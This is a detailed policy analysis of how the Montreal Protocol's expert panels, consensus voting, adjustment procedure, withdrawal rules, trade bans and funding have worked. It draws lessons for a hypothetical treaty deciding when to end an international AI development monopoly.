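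The goal of zero, which Parson's argument also does not explain, owed more to the scientific panel. The panel reported in 1989 that chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double even if every country obeyed the 1987 limits. The ozone hole over Antarctica would close only if chlorine fell from about three parts per billion to two or less, which would require completely ending emissions of CFCs and several other chemicals. Each further year of CFC emissions at the current rate would delay the closing by about five years. These figures gave governments a reason to care about the last 5 per cent of CFCs, which a finding that industry could cut 95 per cent did not.

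Another explanation is commercial interest. Some delegations in Nairobi pointed out that substitutes cost much more than CFCs and would sell only if governments restricted CFCs. According to the synthesis, the substitutes were expected to cost two to five times as much. Several large chemical companies had already begun building plants to make them, so these companies stood to gain from a strict phase-out whatever the technology panel found.

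The organisers of the first technology panel excluded experts from CFC producers until 1990, because negotiators distrusted firms that had long obstructed controls. Companies that would have to pay for the substitutes did most of the panel's work. This suggests that the panel did not simply serve the producers. They still had some influence, since the panel took its forecast of the HCFC market from the chemical industry.

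Parson's case is therefore strongest on the timing of the cuts. Governments could set dates for ending particular uses because engineers had told them what each industry could do, and companies could meet those dates partly because the same engineers had worked on the problem. His essay predates the parties' 2007 decision to speed up the HCFC phase-out, so it cannot show whether the same process led to later tightening.

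The technology panel helped companies comply with a restriction, and each success made it easier to tighten that restriction. Experts asked whether to end an AI monopoly would instead be judging whether to lift a restriction. This difference matters a lot, because companies shut out of the field would have a strong interest in the experts saying yes, and few would need the experts' help to comply with the answer.

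### Experts from the industries they assess

An obvious criticism of TEAP is that many of its experts judge their own industries. Engineers may exaggerate the difficulty of replacing a chemical their employer depends on, or how well a substitute their employer sells works. Parson describes both risks, and attributes the low estimates of 1979 partly to a lack of independent knowledge to challenge industry's claims.

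The technology panel's organisers decided early on that most of the expertise they needed was in private companies. A university chemist can explain how a solvent works, but an electronics company knows whether its circuit boards will fail without it. To limit bias, the organisers brought together people who understood the same technology but had different interests in it. The maker of one cleaning fluid would sit alongside makers of rival products and the companies that would have to buy these products. All of them could spot a weak technical claim, and some had a reason to expose it.

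This method sometimes failed. Parson writes that when companies thought they could block further controls, they sent few serious participants and the reports were technically weak. When a finding was likely to bring one firm large gains at another's expense, participants held back information.

The terms of reference add rules on conflicts of interest. A conflict exists if a member, or the member's partner or dependant, has a current interest that a reasonable person would expect to significantly impair the member's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. Every year, members must declare relevant jobs, shares, patents and research grants, and who pays for their work on the panel. They must report any important change within 30 days.

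A declared interest does not automatically exclude a member. A strong opinion, a past job that no longer affects a member's work, and the mere possibility of a future job do not count as conflicts, but a pending job application does. Members may keep some information private on grounds such as national security or commercial confidentiality, but they must declare that they are withholding something and stay out of all discussions and decisions on the subject.

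The co-chairs first try to settle a suspected conflict of interest with the member. They can consult an advisory body of officers from the parties' meetings, and TEAP can ask for an outside mediator. If this fails, three-quarters of the other TEAP members can bar the colleague from a defined area of work. On a panel of 20, this takes 15 of the other 19 members, so five of them can block the exclusion even if the rest support it. For an ordinary committee member, the committee's co-chairs decide, and the member can appeal to TEAP.

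This is a demanding standard for a panel that enforces its own rules. A stricter rule, such as a ban on anyone employed in the industry, would remove many of the people whose knowledge makes the reports useful. The arrangement is reasonable as long as the panel can find well-informed people with opposing interests.

An AI monopoly would make such people hard to find. Chemical companies competed, so TEAP could check one company's claims against another's. If a single consortium did all frontier AI development, most people with current knowledge of it would work there or have recently left. TEAP's rules would generally treat those who had left as free of conflict, even if they remained loyal to the consortium or resented it. The rule on confidential information would cause more trouble, because experts bound to secrecy about the consortium's systems would have to leave the discussions in which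 governments most needed them.

### The 2026 assessments and changes to TEAP

All three panels have full assessments due in 2026. The parties suggested subjects for these assessments in UNEP's *Decision XXXV/3*. TEAP has also had a heavy annual workload. Its *2026 Progress Report* (2026) runs to four volumes and covers topics such as halon supplies, the handling of old refrigerants and HFC-23 emissions.

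Two of the volumes estimate how much money the Multilateral Fund will need for 2027–2029. TEAP published its first estimate in May. Governments discussed it in July and, as the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) reported, gave the panel further guidance for a supplementary report in September. Governments therefore influenced what the experts calculated, and they kept the decision on the amount for themselves.

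At the same July meeting, governments considered options for reorganising TEAP and its committees before their annual meeting in November, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. They can make such changes by ordinary decision, without amending the treaty. They approved TEAP's earlier terms of reference in 1996, later revised the disclosure rules in UNEP's *Decision XVIII/19*, and replaced the whole text in 2012. This has let them adapt the panel to new chemicals and concerns, but it also means that governments unhappy with their experts could restructure the panel. If an AI treaty required a certificate from its experts to end exclusivity, it would need to put the rules for appointing them in the treaty itself, so that a meeting could not easily change them before an important finding.

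## The adjustments adopted since 1990 and whether any party was outvoted

The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings since 1990, each time by consensus, so no party has been outvoted. The rule that lets a two-thirds majority bind all parties is therefore untested, and any effect it has had on the bargaining can only be inferred.

### What each adjustment changed

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists every set of adjustments from London in 1990 to Quito in 2018. The table gives the main changes. Its limits apply to developed countries unless a row names Article 5 parties, and the percentages are shares of each chemical's baseline.

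| Meeting | Chemicals | Old limit | New limit | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFCs | 50% from mid-1998 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | 7 March 1991 |
| London, 1990 | Halons | 100% from 1992 | 50% from 1995, zero from 2000 | 7 March 1991 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFCs | Zero from 2000 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 | 22 September 1993 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Halons | Zero from 2000 | Zero from 1994 | 22 September 1993 |
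| Copenhagen, 1992 | Carbon tetrachloride | Zero from 2000 | Zero from 1996 | 22 September 1993 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Methyl chloroform | Zero from 2005 | Zero from 1996 | 22 September 1993 |
| Vienna, 1995 | HCFCs | Ceiling using 3.1% of past CFC consumption | Ceiling using 2.8% | 5 August 1996 |
| Vienna, 1995 | HCFCs, Article 5 parties | None set | 2015 level from 2016, zero from 2040 | 5 August 1996 |
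| Vienna, 1995 | Methyl bromide | 100% from 1995 | 75% from 2001, 50% from 2005, zero from 2010 | 1 January 1997 |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide | Zero from 2010 | 75% from 1999, 50% from 2001, 30% from 2003, zero from 2005 | 5 June 1998 |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide, Article 5 parties | 100% from 2002 | 80% from 2005, zero from 2015 | 5 June 1998 |
| Beijing, 1999 | CFCs, halons and methyl bromide made to supply Article 5 parties | Extra production of 10–15% | Extra production falling to zero by 2010 (methyl bromide: 2015) | July 2000 |
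| Montreal, 2007 | HCFCs | 35% from 2010 | 25% from 2010, and new limits on production | May 2008 |
| Montreal, 2007 | HCFCs, Article 5 parties | 2015 level from 2016, zero from 2040 | 2009–10 level from 2013, zero from 2030 apart from servicing | May 2008 |
| Quito, 2018 | HCFCs | Small allowance after phase-out, for servicing cooling equipment | Same allowance, for a few more uses | June 2019 |

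Most of these changes brought a deadline closer. The United Nations text of the 1990 adjustments, adopted in London, also commits the parties to review the CFC limits in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". At that review, in Copenhagen, they made the end date four years earlier.

The Vienna adjustments, as the United Nations published them, gave developing countries until 2010 to phase out CFCs. Their ten-year delay ran from the London end date of 2000. Had it run from the earlier Copenhagen date of 1996, the deadline would have been 2006.

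The 1997 adjustments, which should bind every party, appear to have bound the United States, although a published copy carries the remark "not in force for the United States". The United Nations notice in that copy also contained the Montreal Amendment, which each country had to ratify, and the remark probably refers to the amendment. The United States later asked the other parties for exemptions from the 2005 limit on methyl bromide, which it would not have needed if the limit had not applied.

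Five of the seven meetings took place in the first decade. By 1999 nearly every listed chemical had an early end date, and HCFCs were the main exception.

Governments have adopted no adjustment since Quito. In 2023 they considered changing the HFC baselines of some developing countries whose consumption had dropped during the pandemic, but dealt with the matter in an ordinary decision. In July 2025 they reviewed the HCFC servicing allowance for developing countries and did not change it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's reports on the meetings of November 2025 and July 2026 list no proposed adjustment among the main items. In July 2026 Lesotho asked for a study of nitrous oxide, an ozone-depleting gas the treaty does not control, and then withdrew the request. Controlling that gas would require an amendment rather than an adjustment.

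### The evidence on voting

The best evidence that the parties have never voted is a November 2025 dispute over a seat on the Implementation Committee, a ten-member body that examines breaches of the treaty. The Eastern European group had put forward no candidate, so Czechia nominated itself. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), 24 other governments wanted Czechia on the list of nominees, while Russia, supported by Kyrgyzstan, objected. The parties failed to agree and postponed the choice to an extraordinary meeting the following July.

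Megumi Seki, who heads the Ozone Secretariat, told delegates in Bangkok in July 2026 that she hoped they would not have to vote. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported her as saying that a vote "would be a first under the Montreal Protocol". The delegates settled the membership by acclamation on 14 July, and the Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026) describes their relief at avoiding an "unprecedented vote". The last adjustment dates from 2018, so if the parties had never voted by July 2026, no adjustment had been put to a vote.

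One source conflicts with the account given by the head of the treaty's own secretariat. Grist's *UN Climate Talks Are Built on Consensus. That’s Part of the Problem* (2025) states that the Montreal parties "didn't vote on anything until 2016", which implies that they voted then. The secretariat head is more likely to be right, but even if she is wrong, the parties adopted no adjustment in 2016. Their main decision that year was the Kigali Amendment, which they adopted by consensus, according to the *HFC Primer* (2024) by IGSD, an environmental policy institute.

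When the parties have disagreed, they have usually postponed the decision. In 2003 they could not agree on how much methyl bromide to exempt from the coming phase-out, so they called the first extraordinary meeting in the treaty's history. In 2005 the European Community proposed adjusting the methyl bromide schedule for developing countries. The parties deferred the proposal and have never adopted such a change.

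Some lawyers think the voting rule matters even though nobody uses it. Melissa Blue Sky of the Center for International Environmental Law told Grist that consensus works only because of the "threat of a vote". Under a pure consensus rule, one determined government can hold out for almost any concession. If the others can outvote that government, it can expect only the concessions they would make to avoid a vote, so it has a reason to settle early.

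But the threat works only if the objector believes the others would carry it out. After nearly four decades without a vote, a delegate could reasonably doubt that they would. In the Czech dispute, the parties left a committee unable to meet for about eight months rather than vote. They might still vote on something more important than a committee seat, such as a dangerous chemical.

Every adjustment has been adopted by consensus, but the record of adoptions cannot show whether governments agreed because they feared losing a vote or never thought a vote would happen. Accounts of the bargaining provide more evidence, and one of the fullest covers the 2007 adjustment.

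### The 2007 agreement on HCFCs

By 2007 HCFCs had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators, air conditioners and foams. HCFC consumption was growing in developing countries, which did not have to limit it until 2016 or end it until 2040.

*Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer*, a US Environmental Protection Agency page, lists six proposals for a faster phase-out. They came from the United States; Norway, Iceland and Switzerland together; Argentina and Brazil together; Mauritania; Mauritius; and the Federated States of Micronesia. Under the six-month rule, governments had to receive the proposals by about mid-March to consider them in Montreal that September.

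The faster phase-out of HCFCs was meant to protect the climate as well as the ozone layer, because HCFCs are strong greenhouse gases. The United States argued that it would help the climate more than the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty then in force. *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation* estimated that it could prevent emissions equal to 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2040.

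The experts supported a faster phase-out but left large gaps in their analysis. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007), TEAP co-chair Stephen Andersen said the panel recommended acceleration, which was closer to policy advice than its present terms of reference allow. TEAP also expected refrigeration in developing countries to depend on CFCs and HCFCs for some time. Two leaders of its HCFC task force pointed to limits in the case for acceleration. Lambert Kuijpers said the group had not examined whether the alternatives were cost-effective, and Paul Ashford warned that the climate benefits depended on developing substitutes that did not cause much warming.

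Several governments objected:

- Kuwait called a faster phase-out unrealistic, given the growth of Asian cities, rising demand for HCFCs and the lack of alternatives.
- China pointed to missing technology and harm to its economy.
- Japan thought that controlling leaks would do as much good.
- Russia wanted the parties to assess the technical and economic effects first.

The European Community replied that workable and affordable alternatives existed for most uses.

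An open group discussed the proposals on Monday. From Tuesday to Friday a smaller group negotiated in private, with advice from TEAP, the Multilateral Fund and a German development bank. They mainly disagreed about the baseline, the size of the cuts and who would pay.

The choice of baseline mattered because consumption was rising. The United States suggested the average of 2008 and 2009, while many developing countries wanted the average of 2009 and 2010, or later years. If a country consumed 1,000 tonnes in 2008 and its consumption grew by 10 per cent a year, the American baseline would be 1,050 tonnes and the 2009–2010 baseline 1,155. A 10 per cent cut from the 2009–2010 baseline would still allow the country 1,040 tonnes, almost as much as the American baseline with no cut.

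The developing countries got the later baseline on Friday evening and accepted deeper cuts in return. Brazil and Argentina had also asked for a legal link between the new limits and the money to meet them. In the final decision, the parties promised "stable and sufficient" funding to cover all the extra costs, although Japan had wanted to keep contributions to the fund at their existing level.

The table compares the consumption limits before and after the agreement.

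| Parties and period | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries, 2010 | 35% of baseline | 25% |
| Developed countries, 2015 | 10% | 10% |
| Developed countries, 2020–2030 | 0.5%, for servicing old equipment | 0.5%, for servicing old equipment |
| Article 5 parties, 2013 | No limit | Average of 2009 and 2010 |
| Article 5 parties, 2015 | No limit | 90% of that average |
| Article 5 parties, 2020 | 2015 level | 65% |
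| Article 5 parties, 2025 | 2015 level | 32.5% |
| Article 5 parties, 2030–2040 | 2015 level until 2040 | Average of 2.5% a year, for servicing old equipment |

The servicing allowance is an average over ten years, so a country with a baseline of 1,000 tonnes could use more of its 250 tonnes in the early years. The parties promised to review the allowance in 2025, so it was on their agenda that July.

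Developed countries gave up little consumption, since only their limit for 2010 changed. Even that mattered little in Europe. EFCTC (2007), a body representing fluorocarbon producers, noted that the European Union had already decided to ban the sale and use of newly made HCFCs from 2010. Developed countries did accept stricter limits on production. Previously they only had to hold production steady, but now they had to end it by 2020, apart from a temporary allowance for supplying developing countries.

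The parties made these commitments before some of the technical questions were settled. Kuwait had proposed a study of alternatives for cooling in developing countries, including those with very hot climates. The parties approved this study on the same evening as the new limits and asked TEAP to report in 2008. If the adjustment had required experts to certify that alternatives would work everywhere, it would probably have been delayed.

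This account shows little sign that anyone threatened a vote. The supporters included the United States, the European Union and many developing countries, so they may have had enough votes to bind China. But China made far more HCFCs than any other developing country, and the others still needed its factories to change what they made. Delegates may have had the voting rule in mind, but a vote could not have secured that cooperation. The supporters offered time and money, and China accepted the result at the closing session while pointing out how hard it would be.

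The double-majority rule kept a coalition of rich countries from imposing the new schedule by vote, which may explain some of the concessions. But negotiators seeking consensus would have needed to make similar concessions, so the outcome does not prove that the rule caused them.

### The slower route for HFCs

The treaty did not list HFCs, so the parties needed an amendment to control them. *Strengthening the Global Regulation of Hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol* (du Toit, 2024) explains that the treaty's own limits on other chemicals led companies to greatly increase their production of HFCs.

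Island states first proposed controlling HFCs in 2009. Seven years of argument followed, much of it over funding and whether an ozone treaty should regulate gases that do not harm the ozone layer. The European Community, India and Indonesia had raised the same objection in 2007, when they said the climate convention was the right place to deal with the warming effects of phasing out HCFCs.

According to IGSD, 95 parties had submitted proposals for an HFC amendment by 2016, a little under half of the membership and well short of two-thirds. A few weeks before the October meeting in Kigali, the Ozone Secretariat was still combining four proposals into one document. The parties reached agreement on 15 October, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Ratification of the Kigali Amendment* (2017).

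The amendment came into force on 1 January 2019, but only for countries that had ratified it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin counted 169 ratifications in November 2025. The number had risen to 173 by July 2026, leaving 25 parties outside almost ten years after Kigali. Yemen told the 2025 meeting that it was willing to ratify but could not, and referred to a coup. When Japan questioned TEAP's assumption that the 19 developing countries still outside would join, the panel conceded that this was optimistic.

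By comparison, the 2007 adjustment took about fourteen months from the deadline for proposals to its entry into force, and it bound every party. This difference in speed overstates the effect of the procedure, because the parties can also adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. The seven years before Kigali were therefore mainly due to political disagreement, although the wait for ratifications since 2016 is due to the procedure.

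### Asbestos and treaties without a vote

Under the Rotterdam Convention, which covers international trade in hazardous chemicals, experts advise on which chemicals to list and any government can veto a listing. Listed chemicals can still be traded, but importing countries receive information about the dangers and decide whether to accept shipments, and exporting countries must respect their decisions.

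A committee of experts reviews each candidate and makes a recommendation, but the parties can list a chemical only by consensus. The committee recommended listing chrysotile, or white asbestos, which causes cancer. The parties first considered it in 2006 and have failed to agree at every regular conference since, including Geneva in 2025, though few of them dispute that chrysotile meets the criteria for listing. The objectors have included Russia and Kazakhstan, which mine and export it, and for some years Canada, which formerly did both.

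A double majority vote would very likely have listed chrysotile long ago, since the objectors are a small minority. That supports Blue Sky's point about the value of a possible vote. But the comparison with ozone doesn't isolate the effect of the voting rule, because the Rotterdam Convention has no fund like the Montreal Protocol's to pay countries for changing their industries, and asbestos exporters have no substitute to sell instead. Under a double majority rule, they might have fought just as hard and then ignored the result.

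The Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants is a closer match to Rotterdam because it deals with similar chemicals and also relies on an expert committee, but it allows a vote as a last resort. Grist reports that its parties rarely vote and have still phased out several toxic pesticides. In 2015 they voted to list the wood preservative pentachlorophenol over India's objection. Unlike a Montreal Protocol party facing an adjustment, a Stockholm party can decline to be bound by a new listing.

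Consensus rules are also hard to replace. The UN climate convention has never formally adopted its rules of procedure, because Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and their allies objected in 1991 to a clause allowing decisions by a two-thirds vote. Adopting the clause now would require consensus. The drafters of an AI treaty would therefore need to settle the voting rule before governments knew who would gain from blocking a decision.

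A measure may still be delayed after it wins a vote. In 2025 more than 60 members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency, approved rules to reduce ships' greenhouse gas emissions, with 16 against and 24 abstaining. Grist reports that the vote on formally adopting the rules was postponed by a year after the United States intervened.

### Other explanations for the ozone treaty's success

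Gallagher, writing soon after the London meeting, called ozone a "relatively straightforward issue" compared with other environmental problems. If she was right, the parties may have agreed so often because agreement was fairly easy under any voting rule.

The availability of substitutes is the strongest of these explanations. *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* (Talbot, 1992) describes how large chemical companies such as DuPont and Allied Signal developed HCFCs and HFCs and worked with other producers to test their safety. A small number of firms dominated the industry, so governments had few to win over, and those firms could earn money from the replacements.

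Methyl bromide is a useful test because it falls under the same treaty, with the same kind of expert panel and the same voting rule. Farmers had more trouble replacing it than manufacturers had replacing CFCs. At their 2007 meeting, the parties approved up to 3,962 tonnes of methyl bromide for American critical uses in 2009, minus available stocks. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin also lists the CFCs they allowed for medical inhalers in the European Union, Russia and the United States, which total 694 tonnes. Even when weighted for ozone damage, the American methyl bromide allowance was more than three times the total for inhaler CFCs.

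The difference fits the explanation based on substitutes and cannot come from the procedure, although American growers' political influence probably also played a part. Halon-1301 also fits the substitutes explanation. Developed countries had to stop making it by 1994, but airlines still use old supplies to protect aircraft from fire because they lack effective alternatives.

Low cost is a weaker explanation, at least for the early years. Talbot reports that the refrigerant CFC-11 cost $0.50 a pound in 1987, while HFC-134a, a substitute refrigerant, was expected to cost $3 in 1994. The solvent carbon tetrachloride cost $0.25 a pound, and a replacement could cost as much as $1. Rich countries could absorb the increases because the refrigerant is a small part of the price of a refrigerator. China and India had invested heavily in CFC factories and would not join the treaty without technical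 and financial help. The transition became affordable for them largely because other governments agreed to pay for it.

Some parties had also acted before the treaty required them to, as the European Union had with HCFCs. IGSD describes companies and countries cutting HFCs before the Kigali Amendment. A government that has already changed its own rules loses little by making them international, and its companies gain if foreign competitors must follow the same rules. This helps explain why developed countries so often led the push for tighter limits.

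These explanations account for much of the agreement without relying on the threat of a vote. They account less well for why decisions took effect so quickly. All seven sets of adjustments came into force within about a year of adoption. That speed comes from the treaty's text, and the parties benefited from it even though they never voted.

The conditions that made consensus possible would be harder to reproduce in a decision to end an AI monopoly. The parties to the ozone treaty could offer a reluctant country money, extra time and substitutes for the chemicals it gave up. A government that believed wider AI development was dangerous might not see any of these as compensation. The other governments would then be more likely to need a vote, which the ozone parties have always avoided.

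## What binds a government that disagrees

If the parties ever did vote on an adjustment, the result would bind the losing side because every government accepted that possibility when it joined. By agreeing to the procedure, a government consents in advance to decisions it has not yet seen.

*Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) explains that under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which is separate from the Vienna Convention on ozone, each state normally decides for itself whether to accept an amendment. Governments can agree in a particular treaty to be bound by changes they oppose, and the ozone negotiators did so for adjustments.

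Countries that joined later consented to the adjustments made before they joined, as well as to the procedure. Article 17 requires a new party to meet the limits that already apply to the others, subject to the delays for developing countries.

### Whether advance consent is enough

Article 2(9) leaves little doubt that an adjustment is legally binding, but scholars disagree about whether governments should be able to bind one another in this way. Bélanger and Morin, political scientists at Laval University in Quebec, survey the debate. They cite Laurence Helfer's 2008 article "Nonconsensual International Lawmaking" for some writers' concern that states, especially those with few diplomats, could end up with obligations they never agreed to. Others, including Andrew Guzman in "Against Consent" (2011), welcome a way to make rules without everyone's agreement.

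The disagreement is about what counts as consent. Bélanger and Morin distinguish a state's control over a treaty, which includes the power to stop a change for everyone, from its consent, which concerns only its own obligations. A majority vote with a right to opt out removes only the power to stop a change, while a contested adjustment would remove consent as well. On this view, a government that voted no has not consented to the new limit, even though it once agreed to the voting rule. A defender of the ozone procedure would answer that the government knew the rule when it joined and can leave.

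That answer is persuasive as long as later decisions stay close to what a government could have expected. The ozone treaty helps by letting a vote change only the amounts, dates and weightings for chemicals already on its lists. The answer is less persuasive when circumstances have changed a lot. A developing country that accepted HCFC controls in the 1990s could not have known how many air conditioners its people would buy by 2007, when the parties brought the phase-out forward by ten years. Also, only parties present and voting count, so a small state that cannot send a delegate has no say over a limit that will bind it.

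A vote to end an AI monopoly would be easier to foresee than most ozone adjustments. Any government joining the consortium would know that the others might one day end exclusivity over its objection, although it could not know how dangerous the technology would be by then. But the right to leave would be less useful to it, because withdrawing would not restore the monopoly, whereas a government that loses a vote on tightening an ozone limit can withdraw and resume making the chemical.

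### Ways out of an unwanted adjustment

A government cannot accept the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs while refusing its adjustment procedure. Many treaties allow a state to make reservations, which exempt it from particular clauses, but Article 18 of the Protocol forbids them.

The legal way out is to withdraw under Article 19. A party may give the depositary written notice once four years have passed since it took on the treaty's first limit on CFCs. It leaves one year after the depositary receives the notice, or on a later date it chooses. The original parties completed the four-year wait long ago, so they need to give only a year's notice.

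A government that waited for the vote before giving notice of withdrawal might still have to obey the adjustment for a while. Most of the adjustments agreed in Vienna in December 1995 took effect the following August. A government that gave notice the day after the decision would have remained a party until December 1996, four months after the changes took effect. If it had given notice when the secretariat circulated the proposals, at least six months before the meeting, it could have left before August.

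Those four months would have made little difference, because the first cut in methyl bromide was not due until 2001. Ozone limits usually give industry years to prepare, and a dissenting government can use that time to leave the Protocol. A decision to end AI exclusivity could take effect all at once, so the length of the notice period would matter more.

A government also cannot withdraw from one adjustment and keep the rest of the treaty. If it left the treaty, it would lose its vote on future limits, and other countries would no longer owe it compliance with the existing ones.

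Amendments are easier to avoid, because a government can decline to ratify them. As of November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment on HFCs, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The other 22, including Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine, remained full parties to the Protocol without taking on the HFC limits.

The remaining option is to stay in the treaty and ignore the adjustment. This breaks international law, but it requires no formal notice and attracts less attention than withdrawal. Its success depends on whether other governments detect the breach and how they respond.

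### Trade restrictions on countries outside the treaty

Article 4 puts countries outside the Protocol at a trade disadvantage. Parties had to ban imports of the original CFCs and halons from non-parties starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. Later paragraphs extend the bans to other chemicals, and the article provides for import bans on certain products containing the chemicals. Parties must discourage the export to non-parties of technology for making or using controlled substances, and must not give new subsidies, credit or insurance for exporting equipment that would help non-parties produce them.

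The accounting rules add to the pressure. Since 1993 a country has not been able to subtract exports to non-parties when it calculates its consumption. If it makes 100 ODP tonnes of a chemical and exports 20, its consumption is 80 if the buyer is a party but 100 if the buyer is a non-party, so selling to a non-party uses up part of its own allowance.

The Protocol's treatment of non-parties removes most of the advantage of leaving. A non-party can be exempted from the main trade bans if a Meeting of the Parties finds that it complies fully with the limits and it has supplied the data to show this. A country that left to avoid a limit would therefore face the bans. One that left but kept to the limits might still be able to trade, but it would have no vote on them.

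The article also covers countries that join the treaty but refuse some of its controls. In trade, a state that "has not agreed to be bound" by the controls on a substance counts as a non-party for that substance. This puts pressure on governments to ratify amendments. For HFCs, the trade bans begin only when the paragraph containing them takes effect.

The rule probably would not apply to a party that voted against an adjustment and then refused to obey it. Legally, that party agreed to be bound by adjustments when it accepted Article 2(9), so other governments would have to treat it as a party in breach.

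Every country has now joined the Protocol, so the bans on trading the older chemicals with non-members affect almost nobody. Universal membership is what we would expect if the bans had worked, but it does not prove that they did, because developing countries also joined for the money and many companies had their own reasons to change.

An AI treaty could put similar pressure on members by withholding advanced chips from countries that left, and Hausenloy and colleagues already propose export controls for their consortium. The threat would deter a government that wanted to leave to build powerful AI, but it would do little to one that objected to ending the monopoly because it wanted less AI development. Article 4 has the same limitation, since it penalises countries that want looser rules.

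### The Multilateral Fund

The fund gives developing countries a reason to stay, because it must pay their extra costs of complying. The other parties contribute according to the scale the United Nations uses to divide its own costs. If the parties cannot agree on the fund's budget, they can decide it by the same double majority as an adjustment, so developing countries cannot vote themselves more money unless a majority of the other parties agrees.

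Donors also have obligations to developing countries. Under Article 5(6), a developing country that has taken all practicable steps can notify the secretariat that it cannot meet a limit because it has not received enough money or technology. The parties must consider the case at their next meeting. Until then, nobody may start the non-compliance procedure against that country, and the meeting can extend this protection. A developing country that opposed an adjustment would therefore have a legal excuse for delay if the donors failed to pay, but it would still have to comply eventually.

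Donors have recently become less generous. The parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, but only $360 million of that was new contributions, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The rest was unspent money from earlier years. KT Press reports that the fund had received a record $965 million for 2024–2026. During the negotiations, allAfrica reported that TEAP had estimated the need for 2027–2029 at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. The agreed amount was a little over half of the lower figure.

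The secretariat described the package as adequate. If it proves inadequate, developing countries will have less to lose by leaving and stronger grounds for using Article 5(6). An AI consortium that relied on payments or shared benefits to keep its members would have the same problem whenever the richer members cut their contributions.

### The non-compliance procedure

Article 8 deals with parties that stay in the Protocol but break its rules. It sets no penalties itself, but it required the parties, at their first meeting, to approve a procedure for identifying breaches and deciding how to treat the countries responsible. The Implementation Committee examines cases and makes recommendations, and the Meeting of the Parties decides what to do.

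The treaty sets one specific consequence for failing to stop production on time. Article 4A covers a party that has taken all practicable steps but still makes a chemical for its own market after the phase-out date, other than for agreed essential uses. That party must ban exports of used and recycled supplies of the chemical, except for destruction. This stops the country from selling old supplies abroad while it makes new ones.

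The procedure depends heavily on governments' own reports. Atmospheric measurements show more HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, than reported emissions can explain. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged governments to share their data voluntarily. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties failed to agree on a decision about better licensing and data reporting and stronger action against illegal trade. A government that quietly ignored a limit it opposed might therefore go undetected for some time, at least if its emissions were hard to trace to one country.

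### Treaties that let governments opt out

Under the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants, a government can decline a new listing and remain a party. Governments have often done so. Bélanger and Morin found that Australia had accepted none of the 20 substances added to the original 12, while India had accepted eight and China 11.

This protects consent but leaves different rules in force between different members. Bélanger and Morin suggest thinking of a treaty as a set of commitments between pairs of countries. Six members form 15 pairs. If two members reject an amendment, the old rules still govern nine of those pairs, even though two-thirds of the members have accepted the new ones.

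The survey covered 691 environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015. Of these, 335 had rules for amendments, and some had more than one set, which gave 491 procedures. The survey sorted nearly all of them into four types.

| Type | Position of a single government | Share of procedures | Median number of parties | Average amendments per treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | Can stop the change for everyone | 33.8% | 8 | 0.87 |
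| Soft veto | Can stop adoption, or let it pass and stay out | 20.4% | 13 | 0.62 |
| Soft majority | Cannot stop the change but can stay out | 39.3% | 38 | 2.75 |
| Hard majority | Must accept the change or leave | 6.1% | 30 | 1.40 |

The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure fits the hard majority type, the rarest of the four. Only 16 procedures in the survey could bind a state that objected but stayed. In the other hard majority procedures, a state that fails to accept an amendment automatically loses its membership.

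Most of those 16 procedures cover minor matters or protect the states with the most at stake. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, for example, can bind an objecting country to an amendment, but each of its original nuclear-armed parties has a veto. A few let a majority impose important changes on everyone, including one in the African Nuclear-Weapons-Free Zone Treaty, but Bélanger and Morin report that none of the treaties containing them has ever been amended.

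The survey mentions the Protocol only as an example of a treaty that lists chemicals in annexes, and it does not discuss adjustments. The ozone procedure is exceptional because governments have repeatedly used a hard majority rule to make important changes, adopting seven sets of adjustments since 1990. They have never had to use the rule against an objector, so the record does not show whether a dissenting government would obey.

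Powerful states appear to prefer a veto. Treaties that include the United States or Russia use hard veto procedures more often than other treaties do. Hard vetoes are also more common where one member is much richer than the rest. Treaties that include China use soft majority procedures more often, partly because China tends to join large global agreements, where such procedures are common.

These are correlations, and the few hard majority treaties complicate them because their members are also unequal. Bélanger and Morin suggest that a powerful state may accept a hard majority rule because its threat to leave carries more weight. An AI consortium would have few members capable of frontier development, and losing one could ruin it. The strongest members might therefore accept a binding vote while expecting nobody to dare outvote them.

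### An American court on decisions of the parties

A decision that binds governments internationally does not automatically become domestic law. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a case about methyl bromide, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on whether American courts can enforce decisions of the Meeting of the Parties.

An ordinary decision from 1997 set conditions for critical-use exemptions from the 2005 phase-out of methyl bromide. Users had to take all feasible steps to reduce their need, and a country could allow new production only if existing stocks were insufficient. In 2004 the parties granted the United States an 8,942-tonne exemption for 2005, with part of that amount to come from stocks, and repeated that governments should apply the conditions.

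The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then allowed all the new production that the parties had approved. It did not subtract the country's existing stocks, which appeared to be at least as large as the whole exemption, and it let other users draw on those stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the EPA had broken the conditions and therefore the Clean Air Act, which permits exemptions only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol".

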